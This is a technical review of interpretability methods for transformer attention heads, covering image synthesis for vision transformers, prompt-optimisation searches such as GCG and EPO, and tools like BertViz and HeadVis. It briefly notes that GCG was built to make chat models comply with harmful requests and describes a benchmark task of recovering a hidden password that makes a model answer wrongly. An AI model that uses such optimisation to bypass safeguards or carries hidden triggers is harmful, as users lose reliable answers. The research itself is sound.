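Attention lets any patch influence any other from the first layer on, but Ghiasi and colleagues found that a feature's activity stayed close to its cause in the image until the last block, where a feature for shopping carts was about equally active everywhere. ViT-B/16 normally classifies from the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch, and gets 84.20 per cent of ImageNet validation images right. When they applied the trained classifier to single patches instead, without retraining it, accuracy was still 75.75 per cent on average. The last attention layer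 evidently spreads much the same information to every patch, so a last-layer activation map doesn't reliably show which part of the image activated a feature.

### Crowding or arbitrary axes?

Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that each patch has to represent many concepts with 768 numbers, so each number helps represent several concepts, and an image that maximises it mixes them. The feed-forward layer has four times as many numbers and may keep the concepts separate.

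Another possible cause, based on the algebra of the attention head, is that a single query, key or value channel is an arbitrary axis. ViT-B/16 adds position information to the patch vectors at the start and does not rotate its queries and keys, so the axes within a head could be chosen differently without changing the function the model computes.

Comparing keys with feed-forward features cannot distinguish between these explanations, because keys both have fewer numbers and lack a nonlinearity acting on each number separately. The table lists the four possible combinations of these properties. Ghiasi and colleagues tested two of them.

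| | No nonlinearity on each number | Nonlinearity on each number |
|---|---|---|
| 768 numbers per patch | Queries, keys and values: noise | Not tested. Noise if crowding is to blame, readable if arbitrary axes are |
| 3,072 numbers per patch | Not tested. Readable if crowding is to blame, noise if arbitrary axes are | Inner feed-forward layer: readable |

Training two more networks would fill the empty cells. The first would have a feed-forward layer 768 wide that keeps its nonlinearity. The second would have heads of dimension 256, which gives 3,072 numbers for the keys of each patch. Both would need to classify about as well as the original, since a weaker network might have poorer features for other reasons. The people rating the images should not know which network produced them.

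Another experiment would take less compute because it needs no training. It would replace the 64 key channels in each head of the existing model with the 64 key-side singular directions of the query-key matrix, and synthesise images for those. Each head would still have 64 directions and carry the same information, so the images should be no clearer if crowding were the only problem. Clear images would suggest that the original axes were the problem. Noisy images would be harder to interpret, because either crowding or the optimiser could cause them. Randomly rotated axes in the same space would serve as a control.

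There is already some evidence in an appendix to the paper, where Ghiasi and colleagues also synthesised images for the inputs of the attention layers. These inputs have 768 coordinates too, which are axes of the residual stream and have no special status either. Even so, the images were roughly readable in all but the deeper layers. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute this to crowding, since early layers have fewer features to represent.

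The result shows that an arbitrary axis doesn't always produce noise. An axis that mixes a handful of textures may well give an image that looks like a texture. But the result also makes crowding a poor explanation for the noisy images from the early keys, because those keys are weighted sums of the same early inputs. Neither explanation alone accounts for both observations.

For keys, the objective has a further flaw. Summing a key channel over all patches measures the average key, but a head's attention weights depend only on how the keys differ. Suppose a query has the value 1 in some channel, three patches have key values of 1, 2 and 3 there, and no other channel contributes. The attention weights are then 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the optimiser changes the image so that the key values become 6, 7 and 8, the objective rises from 6 to 21 but the weights don't change. (The class token also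 has a key, so if the sum leaves it out, the change does draw attention away from that token.) A better objective would reward a high value at one patch relative to the others. This flaw can't fully explain the noisy images, though, because the images for queries and values were noisy too, and the average does matter for those.

### Attention scores and singular pairs

Attention scores avoid the problem of arbitrary axes. *Explainability Perspectives on a Vision Transformer* (Marx, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an interactive article from ETH Zurich, adapted activation maximisation to these scores to trace what heads focus on from layer to layer. Its abstract reports that both neurons and attention heads focus on more complex patterns at deeper layers. The abstract does not specify which pairs of patches the objective covered, or whether "score" means the match before the softmax or the weight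 after it. Both choices matter, since an optimiser can raise a weight by making the competing patches match worse.

Even with a well-chosen objective, more complex images in deeper layers would be weak evidence about the heads. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, where features become more complex with depth. Any target that reads from a late layer would therefore probably give more complex images than the same target in an early one, even if the target were a score computed with random query and key matrices. Comparing a trained head with such a random head at the same depth would show how much of the pattern comes from the head's learned weights. In their article, Marx and colleagues let readers cover parts of an image to see where each method falls short, and they conclude that no single method is enough to explain a transformer's decisions.

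Another approach starts from the weights and measures how much a head uses each singular pair of its query-key matrix on real images. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* measures the energy each pair contributes on each image, normalises it across the head's pairs, and averages over images. It also divides each pair's energy among interactions dominated by a layer-wide component, by position, or by content.

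The division matters for feature visualisation because a pair that mainly matches positions has no informative image. Suppose a head attends from each patch to the patch on its left. The model adds the same position information whatever the pixels are, and the optimiser can change only the pixels. Maximising the score for this pair would produce whatever content happens to affect the match slightly, making it seem that the head responds to that content. Researchers should therefore check how much of a pair's energy comes from content before synthesising an image for it.

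For a content pair, one could separately optimise one image to maximise the query-side direction at one patch and another image to maximise the key-side direction at another patch. The two images would show what a patch must contain to attend to another patch, and what that other patch must contain to receive the attention. Maximising the product of the two readings would be less informative, because two large negative values give the same score as two large positive ones.

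### Changing the optimiser

Part of the noise may come from the optimisation rather than the target. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method of 2017 to synthesise ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, then averaged their frequency content. The images had much more energy in high frequencies than real photographs. Yet Ghiasi and colleagues found that filtering high frequencies out of test images hurt vision transformers less than it hurt ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. So speckle in a synthetic image is not a sign that the network relies on fine detail to classify images.

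In response, Fel and colleagues developed MACO, the method with the fixed frequency spectrum. They used it on class logits of several networks, on channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of a vision transformer called FlexiViT, and on concept directions in a convolutional network. They also used it to find images that reproduce a given activation pattern in a vision transformer's penultimate layer. None of these targets is a query, key, value or attention score.

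MACO could be used on a key channel, but the result would need careful interpretation. Because MACO imposes a natural frequency spectrum, the speckle would largely disappear whether or not the channel meant anything. A researcher could end up with a natural-looking picture of an arbitrary axis, which is arguably worse than a noisy image that would at least make the viewer suspicious. MACO's random crops and added noise also reduce activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops, the noise and the transparency mask but kept the fixed spectrum, the average logit on FlexiViT rose from 5.12 to 11.7, although the images were less plausible. Removing the mask alone barely changed the logit.

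*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising activations. It collects reference images, usually 50, and looks for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations in several layers of the network. The references are random photographs of the class when the target is a class, and the crops of photographs that activate the neuron most when the target is an inner neuron.

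To compare distributions, the method sorts the activations of each channel. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 9 and 5 at three places in the synthetic image, and its sorted average values in the references are 1, 4 and 6. The method pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on, so the three places get the targets 1, 6 and 4. It then changes the image to reduce the squared differences between the values and their targets. An image that repeats the same dog's eye twenty times would have too many high values in the relevant channel, so this loss penalises the repetition that plain maximisation encourages.

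For inner neurons, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the target neuron, which it estimates by tracing the neuron's activity backwards through the network. A neuron for a bird's beak, for example, may often be active in photographs with grass, and matching all activations without these weights would add grass to the image.

The VITAL images are much easier to recognise than earlier ones. For ViT-L/16, a larger vision transformer, the network itself assigned 99.8 per cent of the VITAL images to the intended class, compared with 44.33 per cent of the MACO images. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognised 68.17 per cent of the VITAL images and 3.93 per cent of the MACO images. It scored 64.78 per cent on real photographs.

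A score above that of real photographs raises the question of where the information in the images comes from. Görgün and colleagues tested this on ResNet50, a convolutional network, by adding 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set. CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.62 to 47.30 per cent, while ResNet50 still classified 99.93 per cent of the images as intended. How recognisable the images are to an outside observer therefore depends a good deal on the references. With older methods, a researcher could check a synthetic image against the top dataset examples. VITAL uses those examples to make its images of inner neurons, so they no longer provide an independent check.

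Görgün and colleagues tested the method on the class outputs of vision transformers and the inner neurons of ResNet50, but not on attention components. Extending it to a head would first require ranking real images by how strongly they activate the head, which again means choosing one of the head's many numbers. A head with several behaviours would pose a further difficulty, but perhaps a manageable one, because some ResNet50 channels respond to unrelated things, such as burritos and dogs' bodies, and the method can produce a separate image for each.

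### Whether synthetic images help people

A clear image is useful only if it helps someone predict what a unit will do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this for convolutional networks in 2021. Participants saw images that strongly activate a unit, then two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and judged which copy activated the unit more. Ghiasi and colleagues summarise the outcome as evidence that real images that strongly activate a feature may be more informative than images synthesised for it.

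Fel and colleagues accept the criticism and suggest that earlier images did poorly because they were unrealistic and researchers used them in isolation. They repeated the experiment with 174 participants, using the class outputs of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than people who saw images made by the 2017 method. The 2017 images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. The vision transformer was harder to predict than either convolutional network.

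This is good evidence that MACO improves on the older method, but the experiment had no group that saw real images, so it doesn't address Zimmermann and colleagues' criticism. The studies by Görgün and colleagues have the same gap. In one, 42 participants made the same kind of choice for nine inner neurons of ResNet50 and were right 95.24 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.89 per cent with MACO and 87.30 per cent with the Fourier method. In another, 58 people rated how closely each synthetic image matched the real crops that most activated the neuron, a measure that strongly favours the real crops.

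A third comparison raises doubts about whether the synthetic images maximise activation. Görgün and colleagues measured how strongly 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 responded to synthetic images and to the 50 real images that activated each neuron most. On average, the MACO and Fourier images activated their target neurons less than the real images did. The researchers ran these methods to compare them with their own proposed replacement, and other settings might do better. Still, an image that activates a unit less than real images do is weak evidence of what the unit responds to most.

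Researchers have also altered networks so that their synthetic images show something unrelated to what the units respond to in real photographs. None of this evidence concerns attention heads, but they are unlikely to be an easier case, since researchers disagree even on what to maximise.

### Features of the residual stream

Other work on vision transformers visualises the residual stream instead of the parts of the attention head. Zhu and Cangelosi synthesised images for single hidden dimensions of ViT-B/16, summed over all tokens, using 1,000 steps of Fourier optimisation. Layers 1 and 2 produced fine dots, lines and stripes. The patterns became more structured in layers 3 and 4, and by layer 5 they were complex and organised across the whole image.

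Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this progression to attention because it lets distant patches interact. Their experiment cannot establish this, because feed-forward layers also write to the hidden dimensions and may have contributed as much as the heads. Measuring attention's share would require maximising only what the attention layer adds, or repeating the synthesis with the attention weights held fixed. A hidden dimension is also an arbitrary axis of the residual stream. The early images are consistent with the roughly readable ones Ghiasi and colleagues obtained from attention inputs in early layers.

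*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses features from sparse autoencoders instead of arbitrary axes, and real images instead of synthetic ones. The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each layer in three vision transformers: a supervised classifier, CLIP and DINOv2, which learns without labels. For each feature, they displayed the images, patches and class that activated it most, and they labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison with raw neurons, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret at every layer.

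This result bears on the crowding explanation. The residual stream evidently has readable directions even where single coordinates are hard to read, so having many concepts in few dimensions does not make them impossible to visualise. But the autoencoder also uses more directions than the stream has dimensions, as one would expect if crowding were real. The result is compatible with a mixture of both causes, and it concerns the residual stream rather than queries or keys.

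Some of the features would have been hard to find by synthesising images. One in the earliest layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the patch grid rather than falling across several patches. The random shifts that remove speckle from synthetic images would also break this alignment, so drawing the corner would do little to raise the feature's activation during optimisation. Other early features respond to particular rows, columns or patches, which no arrangement of pixels could explain.

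The same work links features from layer to layer into circuits. To explain why the model classified a picture as a Granny Smith apple, for example, the researchers traced features for green through the early layers, for round shapes from layer 6, and for the apple itself from layer 9. They also found that a graffiti feature contributed to the class "freight car". Removing such spurious features made the model better at telling images of the true class from images with only the misleading cue, raising the average score (area under the curve) from 0.854 to 0.904. Its ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848.

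These circuits leave out the attention layers. An image has hundreds of patches, and tracking what each patch passes to every other would make the circuit too large to read. The researchers therefore average each feature over all patches and estimate the connections between layers from gradients. Those gradients pass through the attention and feed-forward layers, so the circuit includes their combined effect but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not explain what either kind of layer does. The Granny Smith circuit shows that features for green and for round shapes feed into a feature for the apple, but not which attention head, if any, combined them.

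## Text that drives attention heads in language models

Gradient ascent does not transfer directly from images to text, because it relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly greener. A language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing between "dog" and "cat". Researchers have instead developed other methods for text, which target neurons, output logits and directions in the residual stream. These methods could also be applied to attention heads, but the objective would have to specify much more than it does for a neuron.

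### The space between words

A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The simplest way to adapt activation maximisation to text is to run gradient ascent on these vectors, then replace each with the embedding of the nearest real word. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this on a pair of recurrent networks trained on image captions. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction. Replacing them with real words therefore changes the input drastically and may undo the increase in activation.

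Poerner and colleagues got better results by optimising a weighted mixture of words at each position and gradually forcing the mixture towards one word. If q holds the weights, the mixture is

p = softmax[ (log q + g) / τ ]

where g is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls during the run. Leaving out the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 stay as they are at τ = 1 and become about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. This method, known as the Gumbel-softmax trick, found text that activated the target units more than the best text in the corpus. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the best corpus phrase was about horses and scored 9.45. The synthetic phrase scored 13.32 and mixed horses with motorcycles, so it revealed a second sense that the corpus search had missed.

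The technique worked much less well on BERT, a transformer from Google. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron, but the search often failed to recover even that sentence's activation. Changing one word succeeded more often than changing a whole sentence, but still not reliably.

Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely causes. In one run, "hands" was the best word in the vocabulary for the neuron, but the search gave it very little weight early on and could not recover it as the temperature fell. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly but its neighbours in embedding space did not, so there was no gradient towards it. They had more success reproducing the activations of an entire layer, especially an early one. The optimiser could evidently find real words when the target contained more information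 than one neuron's activation.

Single neurons may also have been poor targets. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel and colleagues synthesised one-word inputs for a random tenth of 9,216 BERT neurons and concluded that individual neurons do not represent clear-cut units such as words.

### Swapping whole tokens

More recent methods use real tokens throughout. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to make chat models comply with harmful requests, uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. If g is the gradient of the activation f at one position, replacing token a with token b should change f by roughly

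Δf ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. The estimate assumes a small step and a swap is a large one, so GCG runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps and keeps the best.

GCG usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended it into evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which maximises

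L_λ(t) = f(t) − λH(t)

Here H is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Lower values mean more predictable text. The best λ differs from unit to unit, so EPO searches with several at once:

1. Start with 8 random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose 8 values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
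2. For each prompt, use the gradient of the whole objective to shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace the token at one random position with a shortlisted one.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ.
5. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts but one and continue from that one, because the search easily gets stuck.

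Suppose one prompt has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 4, and another has 8 and 7. The second scores higher with λ = 0.5 (4.5 against 3), but the first scores higher with λ = 2 (−3 against −6). EPO keeps both, and the surviving prompts form a frontier where activation can rise only if fluency falls.

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. One target was the logit of "dog" minus that of the most likely alternative, and the prompt could not contain "dog". The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" gave a difference of 0.97. "Canine not running is shown by 1. >The" gave 3.24, and a gibberish prompt gave 4.62. The three prompts had perplexities (e to the power H) of 91, 208 and 18,840 respectively, compared with about 40 for a typical 12-token stretch of the model's training text.

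They also ran EPO on several MLP neurons and studied one in layer 10 closely. It responds to "for example", "i.e." and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" activate it especially strongly, so the neuron seems to add up several separate checks. This would be hard to see in ordinary text because people rarely write such combinations. But the highest activation that EPO reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 random starts, so a single run can miss the pattern. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also responds to many unrelated prompts, which the strongest examples do not show.

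The final experiment used 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values than the best text in 100 million tokens of training data. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the range of ordinary text, the training data did slightly better, so EPO's advantage on these directions came from unusual text.

*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses a similar fluent search to look for readable prompts that steer a model away from personas such as a sycophantic one.

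### Whether the text needs to be fluent

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks that tests how well such methods combine activation with fluency. In 205 of the tasks, the method must write text that activates a given SAE feature in the residual stream. The score is the feature's highest activation on any token, divided by its highest activation in corpus examples. Only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counts, since text with lower values often repeats one word.

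They also improved EPO in two ways. EPO-Assist periodically gives the current prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asks for variations. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that activate the feature most, plus a few random ones, and has a second model fill in the rest. Both can change several tokens at once, which helps when changing just one doesn't improve the prompt.

On the 102 features for which Graham and colleagues report activation results, EPO-Inpainting had the highest average score, 3.79, compared with 3.11 for plain EPO and 0.45 for GPT-4o given a description of the feature and corpus examples. It beat the corpus examples on 96.9 per cent of features. The scale is rough, though, as one corpus example scored 35.38 when by definition none should exceed 1. The ranking also changed when the target was the average activation over all tokens. EPO-Inpainting then beat the corpus examples on only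 half the features, and GCG beat every version of EPO.

*ContextBench* also shows how such searches take shortcuts. In another set of tasks, a method must edit one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different word later. EPO inserted the target word itself in 8 of the 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected. To make "rash" the likely description of a healthcare plan, it mentioned shingles, which causes a skin rash.

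In the hardest tasks, the method must recover a secret password that makes a model give wrong answers. EPO found one-token passwords in 5.1 per cent of attempts and never found a password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of any reward until the whole password is in place.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) question whether fluency is worth pursuing. They tested 486 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and compared methods only on raw activation. EPO did worse than plain GCG on 63.2 per cent of the features. In *ContextBench*, EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4 per cent, but most of GCG's text there fell outside the permitted range of fluency.

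When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, activations fell. Three raters, one of them an author, then judged how clearly prompts for 60 SAE features showed the intended pattern, and the penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. The ratings were more closely related to activation strength, with a correlation of 0.645 for GCG. This may not hold for attention heads, because SAE features are meant to respond to one thing each, whereas a head can have several behaviours.

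The researchers' own method, ADAPT, first grows prompts from tokens that the model considers likely, then alternates GCG swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4 per cent of features and received better ratings, partly because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of individual swaps. GCG swaps that raised the activation were barely more likely to come from high on the gradient-ranked shortlist than from low on it, although the largest gains tended to come from near the top.

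Searching from scratch for every target is also slow. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to take a direction as input and write text that activates it. For directions taken from unseen text, the best of 64 attempts reached an average cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best match in 10 million tokens of corpus text. GCG and EPO needed 82 and 280 times as much computing time and did worse. However, a language model wrote worse descriptions of SAE features from the generated text than from corpus text, so stronger activation does not guarantee a better explanation.

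### An objective for an attention head

A limited search found no published attempt to run any of these methods on an attention head, an attention score or a head's output. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) came close to this by running EPO on a residual-stream feature that responds to repeated tokens, and the resulting prompts clearly showed the repetition. Feed-forward layers cannot compare tokens, so attention heads must have contributed to this feature, but the experiment does not show which ones. *InversionView* (2024) generates inputs that reproduce an activation recorded from a real input, so it does not search for a maximum. The paper used these inputs to study a small model that counts characters, including what one of the model's heads might read.

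EPO itself needs only a number with a gradient, which attention scores provide. The harder part is choosing the number. Consider an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. Take a prompt of 12 free tokens after a fixed marker for the beginning of the text, at position 0. Let token 12 be the query and token 5 the key. If the head performs induction, it should attend from 12 to 5 when token 4 is the same as token 12. One possible objective is

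F(t) = s₁₂,₅ − log Σ_{m≠5} exp(s₁₂,ₘ)

where the sum covers all the other tokens that token 12 can attend to, including itself. F is the logarithm of A/(1 − A), where A is the attention weight on token 5. It therefore rises whenever the weight does, but its gradient with respect to s₁₂,₅ is always 1 and does not fade near the ends.

Heads often put nearly all their attention on the marker, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) suggests that this in effect switches a head off. Suppose the marker scores 4, token 5 scores 2 and the other 11 tokens score 0. Token 5 then has a weight of 0.10, and F is −2.18. If a match raises token 5's score to 7, its weight becomes 0.94 and F becomes 2.82. But lowering the marker's score to −1 would also raise token 5's weight, to 0.39, without improving the match. The marker's key is the same in every prompt, because no token comes before it,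 but the optimiser can still lower the marker's score by changing the query. Researchers should therefore report the individual scores along with F.

A single swap can create the match by changing either token 4 or token 12 to equal the other. If the matching token is on the shortlist of 512, each copy in EPO has a 1 in 3,072 chance of making the swap at either position. With 256 copies per round, this should take about 12 rounds. It would take nearly 1,200 if EPO instead drew replacements at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The search depends heavily on the shortlist, so the noisy gradients that Cardoso and colleagues measured could be a serious obstacle.

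Text that drives a head may be harder to find when the head matches two different features, as in the toy model of Franco and colleagues. If the attention score is the product of the two features and the prompt contains neither, adding only one leaves the score at zero. For such heads it would be safer to start from real text in which the head already attends strongly, change the key token while holding the query token fixed, and then do the reverse.

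The fluency term creates a problem specific to induction. Repeated text has low cross-entropy under a language model, so the term rewards repetition whichever head is the target. A repeated word in the result would therefore be weak evidence about the head. Running the search with λ = 0, and again on an unrelated head, would show how much of the repetition came from the fluency term.

Even a clean result such as "dog … dog" is only one instance of the rule. One could test the rule by replacing both words with the same new word, which should leave the attention weight high, and then replacing only one, which should lower it. A head that always attends seven tokens back would keep a high weight in both cases.

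F measures only where the head attends. To include what the head writes, the objective also needs a direction along which to measure the output. For a copying head, this should be the direction that raises the probability of token 5, so it changes whenever the search changes that token. Adding the output along this direction to F could let the optimiser raise one term without raising the other, as happened when Shabalin and colleagues tried to activate two features at once. They replaced the sum with a function close to (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10, which gives 5,120 for activations of 5 and 5 but only 10 for activations of 10 and 0. For a head, it may be simpler to search with F alone and then measure whether the head's output makes token 5 more likely to come next.

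## Reading a head from its behaviour on real text

Top dataset examples, the other half of feature visualisation, need no search because the text already exists, but a researcher still has to decide what counts as a strong response. For an MLP neuron, the researcher can rank texts by a single activation and highlight the tokens where it was high. A head gives a weight to every pair of tokens, so the display has to show where each token attends and how strongly, and the ranking has to reduce all those weights to one number.

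### BertViz and AttentionViz

Early tools did no ranking and showed one text at a time. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, which has three views. The first prints the tokens of a text in two columns and joins them with lines that are heavier where the attention weight is higher. The second shows a thumbnail of every head's pattern on the same text, or 384 patterns for the larger version of BERT. The third shows how each coordinate of a query and a key contributes to their dot product.

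In GPT-2, Vig found heads that linked each word to the one before it, and others that linked the items of a list. One head seemed to link pronouns to the people they referred to. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", it attended strongly from "She" to "nurse", while from "He" it attended more to "doctor". GPT-2's continuations assigned the pronouns the same way. This suggests a gender bias and a place to look for it, but Vig didn't test whether changing the head's attention would change the continuations.

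The coordinate view showed why another head's attention faded with distance. Its queries were nearly the same at every token except the first, so the content of the text barely mattered, and a few coordinates accounted for most of the fading. The finding about coordinates is weaker because the concentration might disappear under a change of axes inside the head, whereas identical queries would stay identical.

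BertViz did not show the value vectors, and Vig listed adding them as future work. It also showed a head's behaviour only on texts the user thought to try.

In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) plotted each head's queries and keys from 200 sentences together, about 10,000 points per head, so that a query would tend to lie near the keys it attends to. Attention depends on dot products rather than distances, so they first made two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. They added the same vector to every key, which adds the same amount to all the scores for a given query. They also multiplied all the queries by a constant c and divided all the keys by it, choosing c so that distance tracked the dot product as closely as possible. The average rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product was −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2, where −1 would mean that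 a smaller distance always goes with a larger dot product.

Some heads produced recognisable shapes. In BERT, a spiral meant that each token attends to the next one. In a vision transformer, Yeh and colleagues found one head that arranged grey patches by brightness and another that arranged coloured patches by hue. They also noticed that many GPT-2 heads, especially in later layers, give most of their attention to the first token of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink because it receives attention even though its content matters little.

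AttentionViz also leaves out the values, so it shows what a head matches but not what it passes on. Yeh and colleagues expect a few thousand tokens to be enough for large-scale patterns, but a behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens would probably not appear in a sample that small. One machine-learning researcher they interviewed liked the spirals but wondered whether to trust them, since reducing 64 dimensions to two or three distorts distances.

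### How HeadVis selects and shows examples

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, comes much closer to a feature-visualisation page for a head. A script runs a dataset through the model and records each head's attention on every text. For each head, it then sorts the texts into ten groups by their highest attention weight and samples examples from each group. The code release specifies that this maximum should ignore the first token, both as a query and as a key. Otherwise, an attention sink could put almost any text near the top.

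On the page, each token's colour shows the largest attention weight that token gives to any other. Pointing at a token shows where its attention goes, and pressing a key switches the colours to show the largest weight each token receives. The lower groups of examples are useful because the strongest examples can all come from one behaviour, with a weaker behaviour appearing only in the lower groups.

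Ranking texts by attention weight ignores how much the head writes. A text can rank first because one token attends to another with a weight of 0.99, even if the head then writes almost nothing. A head that spreads its attention over fifty tokens will have low weights everywhere, even if the sum it writes is large. HeadVis partly compensates with a second view that selects token pairs by the size of the head's output.

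For each of those pairs, the script collects the query, the key and the output, which is the attended token's vector after the OV circuit, scaled by the attention weight. It then runs principal component analysis (PCA) on each of the three sets. PCA finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most, so one can plot them in two or three dimensions. If the points form separate clusters, the head may have several behaviours.

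Luger and colleagues use these plots to generate hypotheses and warn against treating the plots as tests. The directions with the most variance may have no effect on the attention score, and behaviours may be separable only in dimensions that the plot leaves out. A clear separation among outputs is also better evidence than one among queries or keys, because the query and key plots depend on the head's arbitrary internal axes and the output plot does not.

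HeadVis also computes summary statistics for every head, such as how much it attends to the previous token and how widely it spreads its attention (its entropy). A scatter plot of all the heads then shows which ones are extreme and perhaps worth reading first. Some such filter is necessary because there are so many heads. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. All these pages draw on the same text collection, so behaviours that are rare in it may not appear.

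The full tool accepts any text the user types and can rank all heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens. It can also split a score into contributions from pairs of features. Luger and colleagues demonstrated these functions on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Induction, exact and approximate

Induction heads are the best-known attention heads with a readable behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. At the second A in a sequence A B … A, the head must attend to B and make B more likely to come next. The tokens are random so that a head cannot pass the test by attending to words that would fit in ordinary English.

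The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the vector at B also contains the information that the previous token was A. The induction head's query at the second A matches that information, and its OV circuit copies B. Lin and Chanin show the result in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model. In a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attends from each piece of the name to the token that followed that piece the last time it appeared.

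Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads in larger models match approximately. Such a head would find something earlier in the text that is similar to the current token, then predict something similar to what followed it. For instance, a head could translate word by word by matching a word with its counterpart in another language. They gave examples of heads that behaved this way, including on translation, but couldn't yet prove the mechanism in general.

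The first case study in HeadVis traces one such match. Luger and colleagues searched for heads with a high induction score, the average attention weight on token pairs that fit the literal induction pattern in ordinary text. High-scoring heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. One middle-layer head attended from "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm", as a standard induction head would. But its highest attention weight in the same text, a poem, was from "gleam", which had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

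Luger and colleagues split the attention score into feature pairs and found that the head had matched the rhyme. The leading pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the head copied the line break, which made another one more likely after "gleam". Only its choice of where to attend was approximate. They also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

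The induction score identified this head only because the head also does some literal copying. The score counts only exact matches, so a head that matched only rhymes could score close to zero and be missed.

Heads with the same label can also differ in how much text they need to match. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, 5.1 and 5.5 (heads 1 and 5). The features associated with 5.1 suggested that it attends only when at least two tokens match, as in completing "A B C … A B" with C. On random repeated tokens, 5.1's attention to the predicted token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the match grew longer, while 5.5's was already 0.7 with a short match.

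They then took real texts with long matches and replaced the earlier A with a random token, which left only B to match. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. A list of top examples could easily have hidden this difference, since both heads respond to long repeats.

### A head with three behaviours

Earlier research on how a model decides where to break lines identified a group of heads that measure the width of the current line. One of them is the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links line breaks, the pieces of long words and the two halves of a year. Only linking line breaks relates to line width, but the three behaviours together account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw in HeadVis. For example, the head attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model's tokeniser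 splits in two.

The three behaviours form separate clusters in the query and key plots as well as among the outputs. Luger and colleagues coloured the points using simple rules about the tokens, such as "the key is 1 and the query is a three-digit number right after it", and didn't use these rules to compute the plots. The separation isn't conclusive, because a line break and a digit start out with different vectors and might remain somewhat separate even if the head treated them alike. A stronger test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check that together they reproduce the original, which nobody has done for this head. But the token patterns are so distinct, and cover so many of the examples, that the three behaviours seem unlikely to share a single purpose.

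When Luger and colleagues kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The examples and the feature pairs behind them had all suggested that it links the halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers offer no explanation for the cut-off.

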